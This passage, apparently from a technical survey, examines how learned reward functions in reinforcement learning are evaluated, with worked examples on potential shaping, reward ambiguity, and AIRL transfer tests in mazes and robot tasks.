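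According to the formula, an outcome that starts with zero probability stays there, whatever its score. A robot that never opened the wrong drawer before training would therefore not learn to do so, and Robometer would appear not to reward that mistake. But real training can also produce new behaviour, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Still, they used the initial policy's rollouts to predict correctly whether wrong-object failures would increase in each of nine sets of training runs. They made seven of those predictions before training.

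The same reward model can raise the success rate under light training and lower it under heavy training. In a more restricted version of the drawer task, one algorithm optimised Robometer hard enough that the policy came to rely on the highest-scoring behaviour, which was opening the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

Any report of a retraining result should therefore state the training budget and starting policy as well as the environment, because changing any one of them can turn a pass into a failure.

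### If only the policy matters

Someone who wants just one policy for one environment doesn't need the second test, because they have little reason to care about the reward and can discard it once the policy is good.

McKinney and colleagues accept this when the policy only has to work passably in its training environment. But they argue that the method is then at most a way of learning a policy from preferences, with a reward that helps during training, and that it has not learned a reward function. They want rewards that other people can reuse, for instance to train a policy with a more powerful algorithm or a different kind of network.

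The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects what a paper can claim. A good policy trained alongside the reward is evidence that the whole procedure works, including the continued supply of comparisons. Only training a new policy on the frozen reward shows whether the reward still works without new comparisons. The defence that only the policy matters also fails if the policy keeps learning after people stop giving feedback, because it is then training on a frozen reward.

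## Why different rewards can pass the same test

Training a new policy on the frozen reward takes away the help that the first policy had, but the new policy still learns and acts in a single environment. A wrong reward can pass this test too. Gleave and colleagues explain such false positives by pointing out that many rewards lead to the desired behaviour in any given environment, and only a small subset of them fit people's preferences. Written out in steps, the argument is:

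1. The score depends on the learned reward only through the policy that the optimiser produces from it in the evaluation environment.
2. Many different rewards produce that same policy there.
3. Some of those rewards produce different policies in other environments.
4. The score therefore can't tell these rewards apart, and it sets no limit on the regret of policies trained on the learned reward elsewhere.

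### Three outcomes

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the argument with an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. People prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward puts C ahead of B. With some invented values:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Learned value | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A policy trained on the learned reward goes to A, which is the right choice, so its regret is 0. If A is out of reach in the deployment environment, a new policy trained on the same reward goes to C and gets 0. It could have gone to B and got 6, so its regret is 6. Blocking B or C instead would not reveal the error, because the agent would still go to A and never have to choose between B and C.

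The original test also doesn't show how bad the failure could be. If the true value of C were −1,000 instead of 0, the agent would still go to A in the evaluation environment and have zero regret. With A blocked, its regret would be 1,006.

Even a learned reward that ranks outcomes correctly can lead to the wrong choice when chance is involved. Take one that gives A 10, B 1 and C 0. It leads to the right choice whenever each action has a certain result. But suppose the agent must choose between B for certain and a gamble with equal chances of A and C. The gamble's true expected reward is 5, less than B's 6. Under the learned reward the gamble's expected reward is also 5, but B's is only 1, so the agent gambles. Rewards learned from comparisons can have this problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward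 Learning*, show that if people always pick the better of two rollouts without error, their choices reveal only an order, which is too little information for environments where chance plays a part.

### What the score can pick up

The judge sees only rollouts, so the score depends on the reward only through the policy, almost by definition. More rollouts or a stricter judge would make the score more precise but would not distinguish two rewards that lead to the same policy.

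The policy gives some information about places it avoids. If the agent tried B and C during training and settled on A, the learned reward probably doesn't score B or C above A. This is how training exposed the false goal in Gleave and colleagues' maze. But it sets only an upper limit on the rewards for B and C. B could be worth anything from just under 10 to minus a million without changing what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal policy's rollouts leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the policy never visits, except that moves into those states must not become attractive. Gleave and colleagues similarly warn that any method that treats the reward as a black box can make predictions only about the transitions it visits during testing.

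One way around the problem is to analyse the learned reward directly. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues that it may be easier to find an error this way than by analysing the policy trained on the reward. This advantage is likely to grow, the paper argues, because more capable agents will have more complicated policies while human objectives will stay about as complicated as they are now.

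### How many rewards share a best policy

Mathematicians have studied this question mostly for inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who judges a learned reward by its policy can at best know that policy exactly, so the limits on what an expert's policy reveals about its reward also apply to the rollout method.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe every reward that has the same best policies as a given one in a fixed environment. Their result amounts to a recipe for making new ones. Pick any number Ψ(s) for each state s, to serve as the value of being there. Then choose the new reward R₂ so that, averaging over the possible next states s′,

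average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] = Ψ(s) if a is a best action in s

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] < Ψ(s) if it is not

Under the new reward, a best action achieves exactly the value assigned to the state, and every other action falls short by any positive amount we choose. The policy determines which actions fall short, but not by how much. In an environment with ten states and four actions, where each state has a single best action, we can therefore choose ten state values and thirty shortfalls freely.

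The recipe covers finite environments. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for much more general state and action spaces, with agents that have an incentive to vary their choices.

### Path and Cliff

The three-outcome example changes which places the agent can reach. Two rewards with the same best policy can also start to favor different policies when every place stays reachable and only the reliability of the agent's movements changes. Gleave and colleagues show this with two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move goes where the agent intends, the best policy under both rewards is to walk along the middle row, so a judge could wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

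Under Cliff, falling off the middle row on one side costs 4, while a detour along the top row costs 1. An agent that never slips never pays the 4, so the size of that penalty has no effect on its route. Once there is a serious risk of slipping, the best policy under Cliff takes the detour, and it no longer matches the best policy under Path. (Gleave and colleagues' direct measure of the distance between rewards, which runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.27 for this pair.)

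If p is the probability of falling once while crossing along the middle row, and we ignore all other effects of slipping, the middle row reduces the total reward by 4p on average and the detour reduces it by 1. The detour is therefore better when p exceeds 1/4, or 1/40 if the penalty is 40 instead of 4. An evaluation without slipping can't distinguish the two penalties, but on a floor where one crossing in ten ends in a fall, the middle row is better with a penalty of 4 and the detour is better with a penalty of 40.

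The learned reward for the car at the junction has the same kind of error. Its crash penalty of −20 instead of −50 did not change the car's choice when pulling out carried a 5% risk of a crash. If the junction becomes safer and the risk falls to 2%, pulling out is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8 under the true reward, and waiting is still worth 9. Under the learned reward, pulling out is worth 9.4, so the trained car pulls out when it should wait.

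### Differences that never matter

Not every difference between two rewards is an error. Some leave the best policies unchanged in every environment, and a fair test should ignore them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified two. One is multiplying the reward by a positive number, which multiplies every return by that number and so keeps policies in the same order. The other is *potential shaping*, which adds

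γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. It works a little like height: the agent gains reward for climbing and loses it for coming back down.

To see why this is harmless, add up the extra reward over a rollout of three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and these terms cancel. Over a long rollout with γ below 1, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends on where the agent starts, which the agent can't control, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount and regret doesn't change. The dynamics don't appear in the sum, so the result holds whatever they are.

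A bonus that does not cancel in this way can ruin a policy. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so with no discounting the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Potential shaping would also take away 3 points for the step back, so the bicycle would lose 2 points on the round trip, as it did before the bonus. In a real case from 1998 that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

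Gleave and colleagues call two rewards *equivalent* if one can be turned into the other by positive scaling and potential shaping:

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies for all starting states and dynamics, as long as the discount stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to a reward may lead to a worse policy.

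Adding a constant c to every reward counts as potential shaping if the rollout goes on forever, because a constant potential of c/(γ − 1) produces a bonus of c at every step. If the rollout can end early, the cancellation requires a potential of zero in the states where it ends, which a nonzero constant potential does not satisfy. When falling over ends the rollout, a positive constant therefore rewards the agent for staying upright, which is how a constant reward was able to teach the Hopper agent something.

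### Rewards that depend on the old dynamics

Potential shaping is harmless only if the reward function takes the next state as input. Many learned rewards take only the current state and action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping in such a reward can stop being harmless when the dynamics change.

Consider an agent that starts in a hall with two doors. In training, the left door leads to a room with the goal and the right door leads to an empty room. The agent gets 10 for finishing in the goal room and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. Now add potential shaping with Φ = 10 for the goal room and 0 everywhere else:

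| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to goal room | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Hall to empty room | 0 | 0 |
| Finish in goal room | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Finish in empty room | 0 | 0 |

Going to the goal room has a return of 9 under both rewards, since the true reward of 10 arrives one step later. But a reward function that depends only on the state and the action can't assign 9 to entering the goal room. It assigns 9 to choosing "left" in the hall and 0 to choosing "right", which is equivalent in training.

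In the test, the rooms behind the doors are swapped. The shaped reward for "left" is still 9, although the left door now leads to the empty room. Finishing in the goal room adds nothing to the shaped reward, so the agent goes left. Its true return is 0 and its regret is 9. Under the original reward, the agent would have gone right. It would also have gone right under the shaped reward if that reward depended on which room the agent enters.

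Fu and colleagues call a reward like this *entangled* with the dynamics. They show that a simple form of adversarial learning ends up with an extreme version, called the advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. In the hall, "left" would score 0 and "right" −9. Such a reward mostly tells a new agent to copy what the expert did in the old environment. (AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, learns the shaping as a separate term so that the reward itself can depend on the state alone.)

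The rollout method may even favour an entangled reward. With the true reward, the agent has to learn that a door is worth choosing because of what happens later. With the advantage function, each action's score already includes its later consequences, so the agent can pick the highest-scoring action at every step. Klassen notes that this kind of shaping would make learning easy, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that shaped rewards can speed up learning in the original environment. As long as the rooms stay where they are, a limited optimiser could therefore produce a better policy from the entangled reward than from the true one.

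When rewards depend on both states and actions, many different rewards can produce the same policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which gives every action some probability. For any such policy, and any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward produces both. Seeing one expert therefore leaves as many free numbers in the reward as there are states, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

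### Opposite rewards with the same average

Letting the reward depend on the next state solves the problem with the doors but creates another. When chance affects which state follows an action, the best policy depends only on the average reward for each action. The rewards for the possible next states can therefore change without changing the best policy, as long as each action's average stays the same.

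Skalse and Abate use a grid where the agent can choose to move up, down, left or right, and where leaving one edge brings it back at the opposite edge. In the learning environment the floor is slippery. An agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions work the same way. These invented rewards have the property they describe:

| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
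|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns 1 on average under the first reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Choosing "left" earns −1 under both, and "up" and "down" earn 0. Every policy therefore earns the same average reward under both. On a floor with good grip, the diagonal movements no longer occur and the two rewards become opposites, so a policy trained on the first always goes right and a policy trained on the second always goes left.

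Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any average rewards for the new environment and find a reward that produces them while still fitting everything in the old one. Skalse and Abate add that even if the dynamics differ in only one state, two rewards that fit the old environment can be as far apart as their measure allows. A small change in the dynamics therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in regret. The result depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. Using more than one environment can narrow the possibilities. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity in the entropy-regularised setting, where agents have an incentive to vary their choices.

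These theorems show that some rewards that pass the test are very bad, but a learning algorithm doesn't pick among the passing rewards at random, let alone pick the worst. A network that scores all rightward movements about equally would fit the data more naturally than one that reverses the sign for moving straight right. The reward learned from comparisons in Gleave and colleagues' maze also kept working after they moved the wall. The argument shows only that a good score in the old environment can't rule out failure in a new one, and experiments are needed to find out how often such failures happen.

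### If deployment matches evaluation

None of this matters to someone who will use the reward only in the environment where they tested it. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity about the reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same outcome in the intended use. In the three-outcome example, an agent that can always reach A will never have to choose between B and C.

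However, the match has to be close. The starting states and the dynamics must both match, and a simulator's dynamics usually differ at least slightly from those of the real world. If people train a new policy for deployment, the discount must match too. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at one place on the way. Suppose the direct route is truly worth 5 and the stop is worth nothing. Potential shaping for γ = 0.9 can add 90 to the reward for going to the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. The penalty arrives one step later, so it counts for 90 and cancels the bonus. With γ = 0.8 it counts for only 80, so the detour appears to be worth 10 and the agent takes it.

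The result also depends on the optimiser, even when the environment stays the same. Two rewards with the same best policy can rank all other policies differently, and Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms may not find the best one. For example, if a weaker optimiser never finds A and returns the best policy it has found, training on the true reward leads to B, with a regret of 4, while training on the learned reward leads to C, with a regret of 10.

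### Policies that sometimes choose worse actions

A best policy reveals little because it never takes its second choice. A policy that takes good actions often and bad ones rarely reveals more. Researchers often assume that human experts behave like this, using a formula much like the one for comparisons:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Such a policy is called *Boltzmann-rational*, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β = 0.5 and the true values from the three-outcome example, the agent goes to A 88% of the time, to B 12% and to C 0.6%. With the learned values, it goes to B 0.6% of the time and to C 12%. Its average true return would then be about 8.8 instead of 9.5, and a judge who watched a few hundred rollouts would notice it going to C too often.

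The advantage shrinks as the policy improves. With β = 2, an agent trained on either reward fails to go to A only about once in 3,000 rollouts, so the judge would need thousands of rollouts to notice the mistake. Training a policy to get the highest possible return removes the choices that would expose the error. The policy's choices are also a reliable guide to the reward only if its randomness follows the formula.

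Skalse and Abate show that, given unlimited rollouts and a policy that follows the formula exactly, the remaining uncertainty is harmless in the same environment, because all rewards that fit the policy rank all possible policies in the same order there. But these rewards can differ by potential shaping and by how they divide an action's average reward among the next states, so they can disagree in a new environment. On the slippery floor, the two opposite rewards give each action the same average, so their Boltzmann-rational policies are identical. In the hall with two doors, the entangled reward and the true reward produce the same probabilities of going left and right until the rooms change places.

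## Testing the reward in a changed environment

A good score in one environment can't rule out failure in another, so an obvious remedy is to test the reward in a second environment. Fu and colleagues did this when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), and Gleave and colleagues credit them with refining the rollout method in this way. The *transfer test* has four steps:

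1. Learn a reward in a training environment and freeze it.
2. Change the dynamics, for example by moving a wall or disabling part of a robot, while keeping the goal the same.
3. Train a new policy on the frozen reward in the changed environment.
4. Measure the new policy's ground-truth return there.

Fu and colleagues used benchmark tasks, with demonstrations from an expert trained on the hidden ground-truth reward.

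### Two comparisons

The return from the last step is hard to interpret by itself, because changing the environment can make a task easier or harder. Fu and colleagues therefore compared it with two other returns in the changed environment.

One baseline is the return of a policy that learned to copy the expert in the training environment and is then run in the changed one without further training. If this policy still does well, the change was too small to require new behaviour, and a reward that only encourages the agent to repeat what the expert did could pass the test. If the policy fails, such a reward should fail too.

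The other is the return of a control policy trained on the ground-truth reward in the changed environment. Without this control, the learned reward could be blamed for a poor result when the task is too hard for the optimiser.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

AIRL is a form of adversarial imitation, so a discriminator and a policy train against each other. Unlike in other such methods, the discriminator has a fixed form:

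D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s)]

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and f is the part that the discriminator learns. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so an ordinary discriminator contains no usable reward. In AIRL, D can be one half only if exp f equals π(a|s), so f still contains information about the expert. For example, f settles at log 0.8, or −0.22, for an action that the expert takes 80% of the time, and at log 0.2, or −1.61, for an action it takes 20% of the time.

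(An action the expert never takes would need an f of minus infinity. The documentation page *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, from the software library imitation, says that the expert's policy must be stochastic, meaning that it varies its choices at random.)

So far this is no use for transfer, because f is the advantage function, which rewards the agent for copying the expert's actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

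f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part, which contains h, has the form of potential shaping. It can absorb the information about which states lead to higher reward later, leaving only the reward itself in g, which depends only on the current state. After training, g is the learned reward.

In the hall with two doors, finishing in the goal room is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. Ignoring a small correction for the expert's randomness, the reward g could be 10 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere, and h could be 10 in the goal room, 9 in the hall and 0 in the empty room. Then f is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left and 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 for going right, which are the advantages from before. If the rooms swap places, a table of f for the old actions would still send the agent left, now into the empty room. But g is still 10 in the goal room, so a new policy trained on g learns to go right.

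### When a state-only reward should transfer

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the ground-truth reward under every dynamics in some set. Their Theorem 5.1 says that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if four conditions hold:

- The ground-truth reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward depends only on the state.
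- Both rewards lead to the same policy in the training environment, for agents that earn a bonus for varying their choices.
- The training environment is *decomposable*. Two states are linked if there is a state, possibly one of the two, from which the agent can reach both in one step. Links form chains, and every state must be linked to every other.

The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, which is harmless unless the agent can end a run early.

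The hall shows why the last condition matters. Both rooms are one step from the hall, so they are linked to each other, but neither is linked to the hall. Suppose a learned reward subtracts 20 from the score of each room and adds 18 to that of the hall. Going left now has a return of 18 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = 9, and going right has a return of 18 + 0.9 × (0 − 20) = 0. These are the true returns, so no demonstration can reveal the error. If the changed environment lets the agent wait in the hall, the agent will stay there forever and collect 18 at every step. This learned reward fails even though it depends only on the state. If waiting had been possible in the training environment, the hall would have been linked to the rooms, and the expert's choice not to wait would have ruled this reward out.

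The theorem also needs a condition that Fu and colleagues leave out. In their proof, the learned reward differs from the true one by

γ × (average of F(s′) over the possible next states) − F(s)

for some function F. Neither reward depends on the action, so this difference must be the same for every action. They conclude that F must be equal for all the states that can follow s. That is correct when every action has a certain result. When results are random, only the averages have to match. In the extreme case, the actions have no effect and the agent drifts at random. All states can then be linked, but every state-only reward makes all actions equally good, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

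When actions have random results, whether F must be constant depends on whether the actions differ enough from one another. An environment with 16 states and four actions with different effects gives three equations per state, or 48 in all, for 16 unknown values of F, which is normally enough to force F to be constant. Fu and colleagues' separate proof that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant assumes deterministic results, so the problem doesn't affect it.

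### Rewards that depend on the next state

Conversely, by Theorem 5.2, if the ground-truth reward depends only on the state, any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

The theorem, as Fu and colleagues state it, covers rewards that take the next state as input, but it is wrong for those rewards. Adding potential shaping to the true reward gives a reward that depends on the next state but has the same best policies under all dynamics. Fu and colleagues describe this result, from Ng and colleagues, in the same paper.

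Their proof is a single example, similar to the hall with two doors, in which a reward for actions fails after the results of the actions are swapped. The example shows that a reward that is not state-only can fail, which is weaker than the theorem's claim that every such reward must fail.

The theorem holds for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Suppose a learned reward scores two actions in the same state differently, in an environment where both lead to the same next state. The actions are equally good under a ground-truth reward that depends only on the state, but the learned reward scores one higher, so the two rewards produce different policies. If rewards can also depend on the next state, the conclusion must allow for potential shaping as well.

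This changes the explanation of why AIRL should transfer. It should transfer because g doesn't depend on the action and h appears only as γh(s′) − h(s), not because h is discarded. Using all of f, calculated from the states the agent actually reaches in the new environment, would give the same best policies as using g alone, even if h were badly wrong. Keeping h could still make training easier or harder.

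### Random dynamics, a moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues' first task has 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn dynamics. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts in one particular state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, up to a constant. When they let g depend on the action too, AIRL recovered a shaped version close to the advantage function. They then drew new dynamics and calculated a policy for each reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the other reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random. Because they calculated both policies from the known dynamics, a weak optimiser can't explain the difference.

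The other two tasks required training by trial and error, using TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO). In one, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze, where the way round the wall is on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant has to run forwards, and the test disables and shrinks its two front legs. The normal ant runs sideways, but the disabled ant has to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, so copying the old movements is useless.

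For the old policy, Fu and colleagues used GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which copies an expert without producing a reusable reward. These are mean ground-truth returns over five runs:

| Policy in the changed environment | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy, moved unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy, AIRL reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy, state-only AIRL reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
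| New policy, ground-truth reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward closed 98% of the gap between the old policy and the control, and in the ant task it closed about half. The reward for states and actions was no better in the maze than reusing the old policy. In the ant task, neither the policy trained on that reward nor the old policy moved the robot forwards.

Fu and colleagues also tested GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method, which scored between −40 and −45 on both tasks with either kind of reward. We can learn little about transfer from these scores, because the method also did badly on the normal ant, where its policy scored 461 and the expert scored 1,538.

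The maze result is good evidence that the state-only reward describes the goal and not just the old route, because the old route is blocked. But it covers only one more environment. The goal stayed in the same place, and a reward with the wrong penalty for something that happens in neither maze would also have passed. To reveal an error, the changed environment has to force the choice that the researcher is worried about. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, only blocking A would expose the error.

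### A penalty that a state-only reward can't express

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated both tasks and found the same ranking. In the maze, state-only AIRL scored −8.07, AIRL with actions −19.28 and the control −4.98. With the disabled ant, state-only AIRL scored 175.5, again less than half of the control's 432.7, and AIRL with actions scored 46.1.

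Fu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ant's ground-truth reward, which includes a penalty for using large forces. That penalty depends on the action, so a state-only reward can't represent it. Their retrained ants moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps. The first condition of Theorem 5.1 fails here. The regret comes at least partly from the form they chose for the reward, so better training would not remove it.

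Qureshi and colleagues' own method learns a reward for states and actions. It ties the shaping term to *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next. This also discourages the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly. Policies trained on this reward scored −7.01 in the maze and 348.4 with the disabled ant, better than state-only AIRL in both. These results are consistent with the corrected Theorem 5.2. Under that theorem, a reward that depends on the action must fail under some dynamics, but those need not include a moved wall or two disabled legs.

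Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance in the original environment. Arnob (2020) notes that the form of AIRL that allows transfer does poorly at imitation. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the policies trained alongside the reward scored 1,239 on the normal ant when the reward included actions and 1,089 when it used only states. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 1,840 and 892. Anyone who chose between the two forms by these scores would have picked the reward that included actions, which failed with the disabled ant.

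### The same maze with a different result

Gleave and colleagues also used the maze with the moved wall, and their AIRL results were much worse. They tested rewards from several methods by training new policies in both versions of the maze. They also reported the return of the policy trained alongside each AIRL reward. "Regression" in this table is a reward learned from the true score of each move, and "false goal" is the reward they built to be wrong near one distant spot.

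| Reward | Policy trained alongside | Retrained, training maze | Retrained, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| False goal | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both AIRL rewards look as good as the true reward when judged by the policies trained alongside them. But new policies trained on these rewards do about as badly as policies trained on the reward with the false goal.

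The reward failed in the changed maze, with a score of −22.7, but it had already failed in the training maze, with a score of −27.3, so moving the wall did not cause the failure. The transfer test uses a new policy in a new environment. Retraining in the original environment separates the effects of these two changes, but Fu and colleagues don't report that result for their maze.

Chance in retraining is an unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the state-only reward in the training maze is so narrow that both ends round to −27.3. PPO, the optimiser in these runs, also did well with the true reward in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable for the moves made by the policy trained alongside them, but not for the different moves of a policy starting from scratch. In the changed maze, the reward from comparisons beat the true reward, and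 their confidence intervals don't overlap, which suggests that the reward from comparisons was easier to learn from rather than that it won by luck.

Fu and colleagues had warned of this in an appendix. A reward learned adversarially can "forget" the signal it gave earlier policies, because the discriminator only has to separate the expert from the current policy. It is then hard to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward. To reduce the problem, they also trained the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

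Nobody has established why the two studies disagree. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g in the maze and ant tasks, while Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers, which can more easily give strange scores to unfamiliar states. The two studies also used different optimisers. Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL for a million steps, whereas a later study considered the maze reward fully learned only after four million. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five AIRL runs, which should have helped, but otherwise left most settings at their defaults because they wanted to test ways of comparing rewards, not rank learning methods.

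The table's comparison is also unfair because the methods used different data. The regression and comparison rewards were trained on fresh samples of behaviour labelled with the true reward, while AIRL had only an expert's demonstrations and its own policy's attempts. The broader data behind the first two may explain much of the difference.

### A proposed condition for transfer

Two papers from 2024 defend AIRL against reports of poor transfer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy:

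rank(P − I) = number of states − 1

Here, I is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of independent rows. The condition means that an agent following the expert's policy must eventually end up in the same group of states wherever it starts. The paper's example has three states, two of which are dead ends. It is decomposable, because the agent can reach all three states from the middle one, but it fails the new condition.

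In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) then use random matrix theory to show that large, randomly drawn environments almost always meet the condition, even with a few obstacles. They conclude that AIRL's design is not what limits transfer.

However, the condition doesn't guarantee transfer. P averages over the expert's actions, so it doesn't show whether different actions have different effects. An environment where actions do nothing can satisfy the condition, and there every state-only reward fits the demonstrations equally well. The proof mistakenly assumes its conclusion by solving its equations for the case where the learned and true rewards do not differ. The random-matrix result may be mathematically correct, but it doesn't show that AIRL's rewards will transfer.

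### Changing only the optimiser

The experiments in the two papers are more useful than the proofs. They compare PPO, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, with SAC (soft actor-critic), which reuses old experience and gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices. A transfer test uses an optimiser twice, first to train a policy while AIRL learns the reward, and then to train the new policy. The researchers tried all four combinations of optimisers on five pairs of environments. Three pairs were mazes with different walls, one was the ant with disabled legs, and one was an ant with legs twice the normal length.

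Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked best in all five cases, with results close to those of SAC trained on the ground-truth reward. Using PPO for both steps beat the remaining methods only when the wall moved from one side of the maze to the other. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever optimiser trained the new policy.

A researcher who retrained only with PPO might therefore have blamed the learned rewards for failures that a different optimiser would have avoided. It is unclear whether PPO would also have failed with the true reward, because the papers include a control with the true reward only for SAC.

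The poor results for rewards learned with SAC are more likely due to the rewards themselves, since they failed with both optimisers. SAC had produced better first policies than PPO on four standard imitation tasks, so here too the method that produced the better first policy did not produce the better reward.

The reason is unsettled. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that SAC's bonus for varied choices adds a term to the learned reward that depends on the old policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes an expert trained without this bonus. If such an expert has a single best action in every state, it takes that action with probability 1, so the extra term, an average of log-probabilities, is zero. The later paper gives a different reason, instability from reusing old data.

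Even if the control succeeds with the same optimiser, the optimiser may still have contributed to the failure, because the learned reward may be harder to learn from than the true one, for example if it includes unhelpful potential shaping. In a small environment, such as the task with 16 states, researchers can find out for certain by calculating the best policy under the learned reward. In larger ones, they can retrain with a second optimiser or a bigger training budget. If the score rises towards the control's, at least part of the original failure came from the training. If every optimiser that succeeds with the true reward fails with the learned one, the reward is the more likely cause.

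## How much testing in several environments can show

A transfer test adds one environment, and it can reveal only errors that affect a choice the agent has to make there. Further environments force further choices. Take again the learned reward that scores outcomes A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, when they are truly worth 10, 6 and 0:

| Test | True values | Learned values | Agent's choice | Regret |
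|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all within reach | 10, 6 and 0 | 10, 1 and 0 | A | 0 |
| A blocked | B 6, C 0 | B 1, C 0 | B | 0 |
| B for certain, or an even chance of A or C | B 6, gamble 5 | B 1, gamble 5 | Gamble | 1 |

Someone who ran only the tests without a gamble would have approved this reward.

### What each test rules out

The learned values of A and C are still 10 and 0, and b is the learned value of B. If the agent picks A when everything is within reach and B when A is blocked, b is between 0 and 10. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worth 10p, so the agent prefers B whenever b is greater than 10p. If the agent passes the test with the even gamble by choosing B, b is therefore above 5. If it also takes a gamble with a 70% chance of A, whose true value of 7 is higher than B's, b is below 7.

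A reward that passes all four tests must have b between 5 and 7. It can still lead to the wrong choice between B and a gamble worth nearly the same, but the loss will be less than 1. Testing more gambles would narrow the range further.

The regret in a failed test can understate the error in the learned reward. The agent trained on the reward with b = 1 had a regret of only 1 on the even gamble. If it were offered an 11% chance of A instead, it would still gamble, because under the learned reward the gamble is worth 1.1 and the certain outcome is worth 1. The certain outcome is actually worth 6, so the agent's regret would be 6 − 1.1 = 4.9.

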